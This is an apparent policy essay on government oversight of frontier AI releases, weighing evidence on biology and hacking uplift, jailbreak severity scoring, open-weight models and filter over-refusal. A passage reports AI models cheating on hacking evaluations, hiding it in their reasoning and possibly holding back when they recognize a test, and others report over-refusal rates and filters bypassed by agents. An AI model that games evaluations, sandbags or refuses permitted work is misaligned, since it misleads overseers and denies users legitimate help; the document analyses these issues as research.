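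### The government-approved customers of GPT-5.6

A list of trusted users also gives officials a new form of control. Even if they cannot ban a subject, they might keep a particular critic or foreign organization from using the best model to work on it. The US government came close to choosing an AI company's customers in June 2026, though nothing suggests it was trying to silence anyone.

OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models on June 26, while Fable was still offline. It had agreed to the administration's request to begin with a small group of customers, roughly 20 according to Quartz (2026). Lutnick's letter readmitting approved organizations to Mythos came the same day, so officials briefly had a say in who could use both companies' strongest models.

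Accounts differ on how much say officials had over GPT-5.6. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that the company had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that the government had to clear customers first, and that in practice OpenAI sent names and officials gave feedback. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026) relays a report that the administration would approve customers case by case, under criteria that remained unclear. The reporting suggests that officials could strike names from the list, which would give them much more power than merely receiving it.

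There was a reasonable case for a delay. The administration reportedly wanted intelligence agencies to look for threats before hostile governments could use the models, and OpenAI was still testing its safeguards. OpenAI accepted the arrangement because it thought this was the quickest route to a general release, but it wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from developers, cyber defenders and partners abroad. In April, ten weeks before it was sending names to the government, the company had also written that it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and had promised objective criteria that it would increasingly apply automatically.

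The preview ended on July 9, after CAISI evaluated the model and the administration approved a broad release. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told CNBC that the process was a "collaborative back and forth" involving Howard Lutnick, the treasury secretary Scott Bessent and Sean Cairncross. Quartz reports that Altman also confirmed continuing talks about a possible government stake in the company. A government that may become a shareholder has its own interest in when the company's product goes on sale, and in whether a rival's does. That is a good reason to want written criteria, although the talks are not evidence that the review was affected.

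Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, calls the current system an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules. Critics quoted by Roytburg and Nolan warn that without published criteria or an appeal process, the government could discriminate between companies and leave those it disfavors with no legal recourse. The same could happen to customers. A security firm missing from OpenAI's list could not have known whether officials had rejected it, OpenAI had never proposed it, or there had been no room.

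### Rules for the officials

The people proposing remedies want different things. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argues that if Washington is going to switch advanced models on and off, Congress must provide "meaningful standards and a defined process". He leaves open whether the country should license such models at all. Agencies normally publish a proposed rule and invite comments, but he notes that an "is-informed" letter skips that step. A statute could still let officials act quickly in emergencies while stating what they must prove and to whom. Amodei also wants a defined process.

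SpeechMap focuses on disclosure and calls for refusal statistics broken down by topic and model version, so that the public can see when the limits change. These statistics could expose an official's attempt to extend a filter from hacking to politics, provided the topics were narrow enough. If a company counted questions about one massacre under "history", a complete block on them might not show in the figures.

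SpeechMap also sees no legitimate reason for officials to keep their demands secret. Anyone can discover what a model refuses by sending it prompts, so in its view secrecy hides only the negotiation. This argument is convincing for the official's name and legal authority, but less so for the technical evidence, because a demand to fix a jailbreak may reveal how the jailbreak works. Security researchers commonly handle this problem by reporting a flaw privately and publishing the details once there is a fix. Officials could similarly disclose the demand at once and the jailbreak method later.

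The duty to disclose would have to cover requests about customers as well as content. A law like the SMART Act, which concerns content moderation, might not cover the request to OpenAI, because that request was about who could use the model.

Neither SpeechMap nor Rozenshtein proposes a specific right of appeal or an expiry date, though both would fit their aims. An appeal would have to be very fast, since the order against Fable lasted 18 days and the GPT-5.6 preview lasted 13. A 30-day expiry date would have changed neither outcome. But safety advocates would worry that a hearing before an order takes effect gives attackers time to use the model. A law could meet both concerns by letting an urgent order take effect immediately and requiring officials to justify it before an independent judge within days, much as American courts have required prompt review of film censors' decisions.

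Expiry dates would better address the filters that remain after an order ends. Since uplift shrinks as other models catch up, a justified filter may become pointless within months. If the requirement lapsed after six months, officials who wanted to keep it would have to test the alternatives again and show that the filter still withheld something an attacker could not easily get elsewhere.

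## How much danger the filters prevent, and whether officials can measure it

If a filter requirement expired every six months, officials who wanted to renew it would have to estimate how much harm the filter still prevented. The disagreement between the three positions depends heavily on that estimate, because even a modest loss of lawful discussion is not justified if the filter stops almost no attacks.

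In principle, officials could estimate how much harm a filter prevents by multiplying three numbers: how many people would try to cause the harm, how much the filter lowers each person's chance of success, and how much damage a successful attempt would do. Researchers have mostly studied the second number, usually by comparing people who have an AI model with people who have only the internet. That comparison measures how much the model helps. The filter probably lowers the chance of success by less than that, because a blocked attacker can still use other models and whatever the filter lets through.

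### Biology on paper and in the laboratory

The first trials found little uplift. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, describes an OpenAI test with 100 participants in which GPT-4 made biological threat plans at most slightly more accurate. It also describes a RAND exercise that found no significant difference between attack plans written with and without a language model. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a 2024 Anthropic trial in which Claude 3 gave 30 experts no significant help. By 2025, Anthropic reported an uplift of 2.53 times for Claude Opus 4, which contributed to its decision to put the model under stricter safeguards.

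Models were also overtaking specialists on written tests. The questions in the Virology Capabilities Test cover practical problems in virus research. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists answering questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026). But a high score doesn't show that a beginner would know what to ask or could put the answer into practice.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, asked 57 people with little biology experience to solve biology problems on a computer, some of which took up to 13 hours. Participants who could use several AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The participants with AI also beat experts without it on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The models often did better alone than the participants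 did with them, so the participants were not getting the most out of them.

The critical essay *Novice Uplift?* points out that accuracy rose only from about 5% to 17%, and that the task closest to real misuse gave the noisiest results. The low starting point matters because a plan that is wrong in most places will fail. Judging by the experts' results, though, the low scores partly reflect how hard the questions were.

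Zhang and colleagues also report one of the few direct findings about filters. Despite the models' safeguards, 89.6% of participants said they had little difficulty getting dual-use information. In 2025, the filters did little to stop a curious beginner. Anthropic has since made its filters much stricter, so the figure probably doesn't apply to Fable 5.

The largest laboratory trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), gave a less alarming result. Researchers randomly assigned 153 people, mostly undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models without safety classifiers. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without human help in a fully equipped laboratory on tasks that model making a virus from its genetic sequence. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people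 completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%).

This null result is imprecise because so few people finished. The data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. The AI group made somewhat more partial progress. Its members were more likely to complete 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and they mastered growing cells about six days sooner. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

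Bad advice probably caused some of the beginners' failures that looked like clumsiness. Some readers had attributed the failures to a lack of *tacit knowledge*, the manual skill and judgement that people acquire only by practice. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a joint analysis by RAND and the biosecurity organization SecureBio, checked this explanation against participants' chats and notebooks. One task required people to choose the right DNA fragments before assembling them. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly because the right fragments were among those they ordered. The notebooks showed that only 33 used the right ones in their last attempt, and 29 of those also used a suitable method. Twelve succeeded. The success rate for the hands-on step could therefore be as high as 41% (12 of 29), compared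 with the 21% (12 of 56) implied by the original count.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions, so a repeat of the trial might find more uplift. But EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) reports that Britain's AISI still sees weaknesses in newer models, which answer biology questions better but struggle to design a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, from start to finish. Both findings may be right, because choosing from a list of 17 fragments is easier than designing a whole plasmid. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small planning trial in which the AI company Reflection found no material uplift from its own model or a Chinese rival. That difference was not statistically significant either, and Reflection was starting laboratory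 trials.

*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) warns against relying on people's inexperience for protection, arguing that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. That may be true of the simplest route, but about 19 in 20 beginners failed at the harder workflow that Hong and colleagues tested, even with free equipment and eight weeks to learn.

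### What has happened to Dean Ball's objections

Dean Ball, who later advised the Trump administration, made the sceptical case in a 2024 essay for his newsletter Hyperdimensional. He doubted that a model trained on internet text would help an attacker much more than the internet itself, and cited RAND's null result. Making a weapon also takes equipment, know-how and a lot of experimenting. He complained that Amodei had warned the Senate about biological attacks based on research that Anthropic would not publish. Because "today's frontier is tomorrow's old news", he also thought rules for leading developers would soon miss their target.

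His doubt that models add to what is already on the internet looks much weaker now, at least for work on a computer. A model can find and explain things a beginner would never find, even if every fact is online somewhere. His point about laboratory work has held up better. Several detailed trials are now public, though governments and companies still withhold some of the most sensitive results.

Ball instead wanted to control physical things, through export rules for DNA synthesis machines, mandatory screening of DNA orders, and identity checks at data centres and automated laboratories. These measures don't restrict speech, and if they worked well, a biology filter would have less harm to prevent. But they remain incomplete. As recently as September, Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, pointed to gaps in DNA screening and in federal rules for risky research.

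Gounder was discussing five cases in which Anthropic had blocked worrying biological work by Claude users. Those users were scientists, whereas the large trials tested beginners. A trained virologist needs much less help and may use it better, so an average for undergraduates could be a poor measure of the risk from the most dangerous group.

### Hacking tests that were out of date within months

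The evidence on hacking shows how quickly a null result can go out of date. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) describe a randomized trial they ran for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. They asked 157 people to attempt three simulated attacks and gave half of the participants AI tools. Most differences between the two groups were not statistically significant, and hardly anyone finished the harder attacks with or without AI. On the easiest attack, AI raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among people with technical backgrounds. The filters hindered people without stopping them altogether, as half of the AI users met refusals and 40% of those users had to follow up three or more times.

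In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, using models on sale in April. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, and the person giving the instructions needed no hacking knowledge. The models' filters evidently did not stop it from solving them. An official who had relied on the January result would have badly underestimated the danger by spring.

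The simulated networks had no one defending them, however, and Sperisen and colleagues note that AI may be helping defenders too. A company is harder to attack than the exercise suggests if its staff use the same tool to find security flaws first. Still, models' hacking abilities are improving quickly. AISI tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

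### Why the same answer can be dangerous one year and harmless later

Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks, which covers only hacking, turns this dependence on timing into a rule. Its four questions correspond to four axes, each with its own score:

| Axis | What lowers the score | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools already do the job, or an expert has to sort good outputs from bad | The output equals an expert's work, or speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
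| Breadth | The jailbreak works on a single flaw | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | The user needs effort and skill with AI models | The model does most of the work |
| Discoverability | Finding the jailbreak takes months, or a trusted person keeps it confidential | It is public or easy to find |

The first axis, capability gain, can determine a jailbreak's level by itself. In the Log4Shell example, a jailbreak that exposed the flaw in December 2021 would score high on this axis, but one that produces the same answer today scores zero and counts as informational, however easy it is to find or use. Anthropic explains that the level changes "because the baseline moved".

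Comparing what a jailbreak provides with what an attacker could get from other models is a sensible way to judge that jailbreak, but it can mislead anyone writing a rule for the whole industry. If two companies release equally capable models on the same day, each can truthfully say that its own filter prevents nothing, because an attacker could use the other model. If both then drop their filters, attackers gain a great deal. For a law that covers every large developer, officials should ask what an attacker could still get if all of those developers complied, which depends mainly on open-weight models.

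### Models that anyone can run without a filter

Once developers release a model's weights, they can't monitor its users or withdraw the model, and users can retrain it to comply with requests it would have refused. In July 2026 UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the best open-weight models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025.

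A filter on hacking abilities therefore only delays attackers, but a delay of months can help defenders, who can use the closed model to find and repair flaws before attackers get an equivalent. The delay may help less in biology, where a new vaccine or screening system takes longer to develop than a software patch. AISI measured only hacking, so the delay in biology could also be much longer or shorter.

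The gap may be wider for the strongest models, whose abilities jumped in spring 2026. In a preliminary joint assessment that July, UK AISI and CAISI (2026) tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. In a simulated attack on a corporate network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the best models did so six or seven times. In 41 tests of exploit writing, it never gained full control of the target, while the strongest models did so about 20 times. Filters on those models were still blocking access to abilities that attackers could not get from a model they could download. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these tasks.

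Moonshot tried a different kind of safeguard in its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced in October. The company removed cyberattack material from the training data before releasing the parameters. It did so as fears grew that AI could speed up hacking, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). Users can't switch off this safeguard as they can a classifier, although further training might restore the missing knowledge.

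Removing the material had a modest effect. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%. Kimi K3 had scored 33%, so the removal cancelled about a sixth of the new model's improvement, and anyone can now download a model that scores more than twice as high as its predecessor. These figures come from Moonshot. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted at the launch that nobody outside the company could check them until it published the parameters, which it did on November 4.

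An American or European filter requirement can't recall an open-weight model that has already been released, so it can only make the best closed models less useful to attackers while they stay ahead of open ones. That may justify a narrow filter on abilities that only the best closed models have, but it is a poor reason to block anything an open-weight model already does well.

### Checking an official's judgement

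When the government ordered Fable 5 offline in June, officials and developers had no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic acknowledged this when it published a draft severity scale after the model returned. Had it been available in June, the scale might have clarified the dispute without ending it. Anthropic would presumably have scored the capability gain in Amazon's report at zero, and an official worried about harder targets would have scored it higher. But the official would have had to name such a target, and someone could have tested the claim.

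Careful testers can read the same evidence differently. Hong and colleagues disagreed with the SecureBio team by 23 people about how many of the same participants had chosen the right DNA. Hong's group counted what people ordered, while the SecureBio team counted what they used. That choice changes the conclusion about tacit knowledge, but an official who receives only a summary would not know about it.

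Danger is also hard to measure because models sometimes cheat on tests. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as breaking a test's rules to reach the goal by a shortcut, such as searching the internet for the solution. Every model AISI checked tried to cheat in some of AISI's hacking tests. The Decoder gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. The models often didn't mention the cheating in their written reasoning, and when testers asked about it, they described it as wrong less than half the time.

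A model that cheats successfully on a test looks more capable than it is, and an official might then demand a filter for an ability it doesn't have. AISI reads the transcripts by hand to prevent this, but a government that wants an answer within days may not allow enough time. Cheating seriously disrupted METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models whose release the administration had delayed for testing. A dangerous ability can also look harmless if the tester writes poor prompts or the model recognizes the test and holds back.

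The systems tested also differ from those the public can use. UK AISI has developers switch off their hacking classifiers for some tests so that it can measure the model's underlying ability. This is the right way to find out what a jailbreak might expose, but it doesn't measure how often the classifier would have stopped an ordinary attacker. Officials need both measurements to judge what a filter prevents.

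Secrecy makes all of these problems harder to spot. Some of it is reasonable, since publishing a set of hacking problems would help attackers and let developers train their models on the answers. But governments can still disclose a lot. A week after Kimi K3's release, UK AISI and CAISI published an assessment in which they named the public benchmark, gave scores and error bars, and warned that their overall estimate rested on that one benchmark. The Commerce Department offered nothing comparable when it stopped Fable 5, although Jeffrey Kessler later cited CAISI when a House committee asked who had evaluated the risk.

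CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, so the secretary who signed the order also oversaw the testers. That doesn't make their work unreliable, and Anthropic had praised it in 2025. Congress can question CAISI's officials and the department's inspector general can audit them, but neither is responsible for repeating the tests. Britain's institute comes closest to an outside check because it has the necessary access and skill and does not answer to Washington. Such a check would become routine if every order had to expire within a few weeks unless a second institute had reproduced the key result.

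### A trial that would settle the question

The missing experiment would compare the same model with and without its filter. Researchers would randomly assign people to three groups and give them harmless tasks that require the same skills as dangerous ones. Everyone would have the internet and the best open-weight model. The second group would also get a leading closed model with its filter on, and the third would get that model with the filter off. The difference in performance between the second and third groups would measure how much help the filter withholds. Comparing the first and second groups would show whether the filtered model still gives more help than people can get elsewhere.

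The trial would have to be large to detect a small effect. If 6% of people succeed with the filter on, roughly as in the trial by Hong and colleagues, a standard calculation shows that it would need about 350 people per group to have a good chance of detecting a doubled success rate with the unfiltered model. Detecting a fivefold increase would take about 40 per group. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold uplift.

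One such trial would not be enough. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends running new trials every six months and starting to pilot designs for experts, and it says the main shortage is of skilled staff, more than money. The comparison could be much cheaper for hacking, because AI agents can replace the human volunteers. AISI could test the same agent with its filter on and off, along with the best open-weight model, against networks that people are actively defending.

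To turn the result into an estimate of harm, officials would also need to know how many people attempt attacks. Aguirre and colleagues recommend a shared database that links misuse of AI to actual attacks, which would help officials estimate hacking attempts. Biological attacks are too rare for this to work, so the number of attempts would remain a guess. Officials could still commit in advance to a threshold, such as halving the success rate, and drop any filter requirement that fails to meet it in two consecutive trials.

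## How much harmless material the filters block

A filter that passed such a trial would still block some harmless requests. Critics expect it to block a great many, while safety advocates say the restricted material is narrow. Both sides can cite measurements from 2025 and 2026, in which the share of requests blocked ranged from 0.05% to nearly 100%, depending mostly on whose requests the testers counted.

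### What Anthropic means to block

Some refusals that look like mistakes to a user are intentional. Anthropic's list for Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers shows where the company draws the line:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Getting past antivirus software, phishing that delivers malware, denial-of-service attacks | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Looking for bugs that companies pay outsiders to report, testing payment networks, breaking out of a virtual machine | Block for now |
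| Low-risk dual use | Research on the dark web, testing encryption protocols | Allow many requests, block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Taking malware apart to see how it works, configuring a firewall, asking about historical flaws | Allow |

Some of these activities are hard to tell apart. Debugging malware is prohibited and reverse engineering it is benign, but an analyst might do something close to both with the same file. Anthropic also acknowledges that defenders regularly use some of the prohibited techniques, such as evading detection.

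Refusing a lawful request from a penetration tester with a signed contract is over-blocking in the ordinary sense, but Anthropic counts the block as correct. Anthropic's figures for "false positives" therefore probably leave out much of the legitimate work that its filters stop.

The filters include a safety margin of probably harmless requests, which Anthropic made "much larger than in any prior launch" for Fable 5. The company didn't say how many more harmless coding requests its classifier has flagged since the June suspension.

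### Rare attackers and common mistakes

Even an accurate classifier blocks more harmless requests than malicious ones when malicious requests are rare. Suppose users send 10 million requests, 100 of them malicious, and the classifier catches 99% of the malicious ones and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. It would block 99 malicious requests and about 100,000 harmless ones.

| Harmless requests wrongly blocked | Number blocked | Harmless blocks per malicious request stopped |
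|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 100,000 | About 1,000 |
| 0.1% | About 10,000 | About 100 |
| 0.01% | About 1,000 | About 10 |

Catching every malicious request instead of 99% would stop only one more in every hundred, so nearly all the improvement in the ratio of harmless to malicious requests blocked has to come from fewer false alarms. Whether the ratio is acceptable depends on what the filter prevents. Refusing a thousand debugging questions might be justified to stop an attack on a hospital but not to stop someone from defacing a website.

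By the same arithmetic, a block is very weak evidence that a user is malicious. At a 1% error rate, about one blocked request in a thousand is malicious. Anthropic has promised to report malicious activity to the government, and if it treated a block as sufficient evidence, almost everyone it reported would be innocent.

Small error rates also add up when a model works through a long task by itself. If a filter has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm at each step, a 100-step task has a 63% chance of at least one. At a 0.1% error rate, the chance is about 10%. These figures assume that errors are independent, but real errors cluster on certain subjects, so most users may never see one while a few see them constantly.

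### Low averages and high rates for biologists

Developers usually report an average over all their traffic. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) tested a filter on 5,000 random conversations from the company's chatbot and found that refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported that a newer version flagged 0.05% of traffic when it ran alongside the live service without blocking anything. Both versions screened only for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

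The average is low partly because most people ask chatbots about things like emails and recipes, which no weapons filter would block. If one request in a thousand concerned work with pathogens, a filter could block half of those and still block only 0.05% of all requests.

Fable 5's filters covered much more. Anthropic said at launch that they affected fewer than 5% of sessions, but this was again an average over all users. Outside evaluators, whose tests contain a lot of science, found higher rates. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Fable passed about 8% of Artificial Analysis's tasks to the older Opus 4.8. On Agents' Last Exam, a set of long tasks, the figure was about 35%. Vals AI reported that Fable refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

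Vals AI also scored Fable with and without a fallback in which an older model, Opus 4.8, answered the questions that the classifiers blocked. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable scored 93.18% with the fallback and ranked second. When Vals AI counted each block as a wrong answer, Fable scored 55.56% and ranked 94th. Users of Anthropic's own apps got the fallback automatically, but programmers who reached the model through its API, the interface for other software, got a refusal unless they had switched the fallback on.

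One anonymous tester checked how far the biology filter reached into schoolwork. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* describes a run of 120 multiple-choice questions from a standard academic test, 15 in each of eight subjects. The filter blocked 43 of them:

- all 15 in high-school biology, including one on why natural selection favours tall giraffes
- 11 in virology
- 9 in college chemistry and 8 in college medicine
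- none in computer security, mathematics, philosophy or econometrics

Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions. The tester emphasized that high-school biology fared worse than virology, but with only 15 questions in each subject, the gap could easily be due to chance. The computer security result seems to conflict with the near-total refusals Vals AI found, probably because the cybersecurity classifier was triggered by practical tasks and not by textbook knowledge, as Anthropic's categories would suggest.

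Journalists had similar experiences. SpeechMap reports tests by The Verge and NBC News in which the fallback activated on questions about what mitochondria are, how mRNA vaccines work and what remains unsolved in cancer research. These anecdotes can't show how often harmless questions are blocked, since reporters publish the most absurd refusals they find. But Anthropic doesn't dispute the pattern, and later wrote that it had "intentionally launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked". Even Andrej Karpathy, who had announced a month earlier that he was joining the company, called the launch safeguards "a little too trigger-happy" (Fortune, 2026).

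### The same task with a safer or more dangerous protein

Broad filters were not new in June. In May 2026 Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, compared how 19 models responded to requests for help with protein design. They wrote 47 sets of three prompts. Within a set the task stayed the same and the protein changed. One version might ask for a molecule that binds to a human protein, the next for one that binds to a tuberculosis protein, and the last for one that binds to a bacterial toxin on a US list of dangerous agents. A separate group of 15 prompts openly asked for help in making something more harmful. The results for seven of the models show how widely they differed:

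| Model | Refused: human protein | Refused: borderline | Refused: dual use | Refused: openly harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.9% | 91.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 2.6% | 17.0% | 96.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% | 100% |
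| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.3% | 1.3% |

Grok refused every openly harmful request and only 3% of the harmless ones. Claude Opus 4.7 refused more than twice as many harmless requests as Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 had already refused every request in the two most dangerous groups. Weidener and colleagues conclude that Anthropic's tightening made the model refuse more harmless requests without making it better at detecting harmful ones.

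That conclusion is only partly justified. Anthropic may have widened the filter to stop jailbreaks, and this test couldn't have detected that benefit because its prompts were plain, undisguised questions. The scoring also treats refusal of a dual-use prompt as correct, although a molecule that binds tightly to a toxin could be the start of an antidote. A model that helps a legitimate toxin researcher therefore scores worse than one that refuses.

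Refusal rates also varied by task. When the target was a harmless human protein, Anthropic's models refused 10.1% of requests to predict a structure and 83.6% of requests to design an enzyme. Weidener and colleagues point out that a refusal at any stage can end an automated research project, because later steps need the output of earlier ones. A filter could therefore stop a laboratory's whole project even if it allowed most of the individual requests.

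### Questions that never reach a filter

Benchmarks for over-refusal use a fixed list of prompts, often chosen because they sound dangerous. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, audited 21 open-weight models and found refusal rates from 0.26% to 40.7% on one such list, OR-Bench. One model refused to help plan a website for debatable content with a focus on freedom of speech. These rates are a poor guide to how often ordinary users meet a refusal, because ordinary users seldom write prompts that sound dangerous. The audit also covered only refusals trained into the models, many of them small or old, and not the separate classifiers that companies like Anthropic run.

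SpeechMap found that few answers to its prompts changed after Fable's return, though it published no figures. This suggests that the new cybersecurity classifier did not noticeably affect answers on other subjects. But SpeechMap tracks what models will help people say, and the new classifier mainly affected code, so SpeechMap's prompts may have missed most of the change, such as debugging sessions that kept switching to Opus 4.8.

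All these measures miss the people who stop asking. If half the biologists on a service leave because it refuses them, the company's overall refusal rate goes down, and the filter seems to have improved. A student who gets one refusal about cell division may assume the whole subject is off limits. Researchers can't count questions that nobody sends, but developers could look for signs of them. If the number of biology questions rose sharply after Anthropic loosened the filter in August, many users had probably been holding back or going elsewhere.

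### How much better classifiers can fix

The optimistic explanation is that over-blocking is an engineering fault. Cunningham and colleagues built a filter that flagged almost 90% less of the traffic than the 2025 system did and was also harder to defeat. In more than 1,700 hours of attempts, no tester found a jailbreak that drew detailed answers to all eight target questions. Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation between how often a model refused harmless prompts and how often it complied with harmful ones, so reducing one kind of mistake does not have to increase the other. Qwen-2.5-7B did well on both measures, refusing 0.80% of the harmless prompts and giving unsafe answers to 0.16% of the harmful ones.

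Developers can make such improvements in several ways. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) describes a training method that rewards a model for useful answers to harmless prompts and uses a second AI model to check that the first didn't refuse. Anthropic rewrote the rules for what Fable's biology filter should catch, spelled out the harmless exceptions with expert advice, and retrained the filter's classifier on new examples.

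In August, Anthropic reported an 85% drop in biology fallbacks, but in its September announcement of Fable 5.1, the company applied that figure only to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine.

Part of the 60% reduction for cybersecurity came from a decision to permit more, rather than from a more accurate classifier. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that users had become less likely to trigger its safeguards. Anthropic described the change as a fall in false positives, but attributed part of it to newly allowing users to look for software vulnerabilities.

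The pessimistic explanation is that companies overblock because one publicized miss hurts them more than a refusal that a user soon forgets. El Touny (2026) argues in *Silenced by Design* that AI companies in general find it easier to refuse than to risk a fine or a scandal, and that small firms are least able to withstand either. However, El Touny's own example fits this explanation poorly. Microsoft's Copilot refused to summarize a published article about military AI, but ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok all summarized it, though their makers face much the same legal risks.

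If a false alarm harms the company by F and a miss harms it by M, the company does best by blocking any request whose probability of being malicious is above F / (F + M). If it considers a miss as bad as 10,000 false alarms, it should block any request with more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being malicious. In the invented field above, 1 request in 100,000 is malicious, so a request that gives the classifier no evidence either way would get through.

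If officials threaten to take the product off the market after a miss, the company might come to consider one miss as bad as a million false alarms. Its cut-off would then drop to one in a million. The same unremarkable request would now be ten times over the cut-off, and the company would block it unless the classifier found positive signs that it was harmless. Anthropic describes its safety margin similarly, saying a request "has to look very clearly safe" to get through.

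A better classifier can reduce false alarms, and a perfect one would make none under either cut-off. A company can instead use the improvement to catch more attackers while blocking just as many harmless requests. In a 2025 study, Anthropic researchers set limits on false alarms, such as an extra 0.5% on a collection of ordinary multi-turn chats, and then chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits. As long as a company keeps such limits unchanged, users may see little benefit from a better classifier.

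Companies can also widen the range of topics that an accurate filter blocks. Anthropic had long blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. When it launched Fable, it said it was no longer sure this was enough, because models had become more useful in real laboratory work and it worried about well-resourced attackers. Five months after Cunningham and colleagues reported a flag rate of 0.05%, the company was blocking questions on most of biology.

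None of this proves that the margin is too wide, since a wise regulator worried about a pandemic would also choose a low cut-off. The company's incentive distorts the filter only if the losses it bears differ from society's. Anthropic doesn't bear the loss when the filter wastes a biologist's week, which encourages it to block too much, but it also couldn't cover the damage from a pandemic, which encourages it to block too little.

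The timing counts against the claim that government penalties are the main cause. Opus 4.7 was refusing three-quarters of harmless protein requests in May, and Fable launched with its biology block three days before the government's order. Weidener and colleagues found no difference between American and Asian models, although they studied so few companies that they could have missed a moderate one, and a Chinese model had the highest rate. The clearest increase in filtering after official pressure came with the cybersecurity classifier of July 1, but Anthropic had relaxed its filter by September. False alarms also hurt performance, as the fall to 94th place on a public science test shows.

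This evidence suggests that engineers can fix some over-blocking, but that it tends to return when a company releases a more capable model and widens the filter again. The incentive probably matters most for people who bring a company little business. Anthropic fixed the over-blocking of everyday health questions before that of professional virology questions. That order makes sense for safety, because virology is more dangerous, but a company responding mainly to the number of complaints would do the same.

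Developers could provide most of the data needed to separate the two explanations. For each version of a classifier, they would publish how many harmful and harmless test requests it blocks at a range of thresholds, along with the chosen threshold and the date of each change. Outsiders would need to keep the test set secret and include disguised attacks as well as real questions from virologists, penetration testers and students. If false alarms fell while the share of attacks caught stayed the same, engineering would explain the improvement. If the classifier became more accurate but the company kept moving the threshold so that harmless users gained nothing, the incentive would be the better explanation. The evidence for the incentive would be stronger if the company tightened the threshold just after a call from an official, with no new jailbreak to explain the change.

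## Secrecy over nuclear, cryptographic and virus research

Critics of required filters expect restrictions on information about weapons or hacking to spread to other subjects. AI filters are too new to show whether this will happen, but governments have restricted other dangerous technical knowledge since the 1940s. The closest precedents are restrictions on nuclear, cryptographic and virus research. In each case, officials feared that publishing a method would help an enemy, while people outside government wanted to publish it anyway.

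### Secret from the moment someone thinks of it

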